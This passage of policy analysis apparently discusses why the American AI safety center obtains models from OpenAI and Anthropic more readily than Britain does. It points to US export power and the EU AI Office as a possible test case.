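The simplest explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. The US government can restrict their exports, as it did to Anthropic in June, so an informal White House request carries a threat that a British one does not. This would also explain why the American center can get models despite its small budget and its troubles with the White House.

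Two well-documented cases are too few to separate these causes, because Britain and the United States differ in money, staff, political backing and power over the companies all at once. The AI Office's powers in Europe are only four months old. A clearer test would come if the White House asked a developer to withhold a model already on sale in Europe, because the company would have to choose between an informal American request and a legal order from the AI Office.
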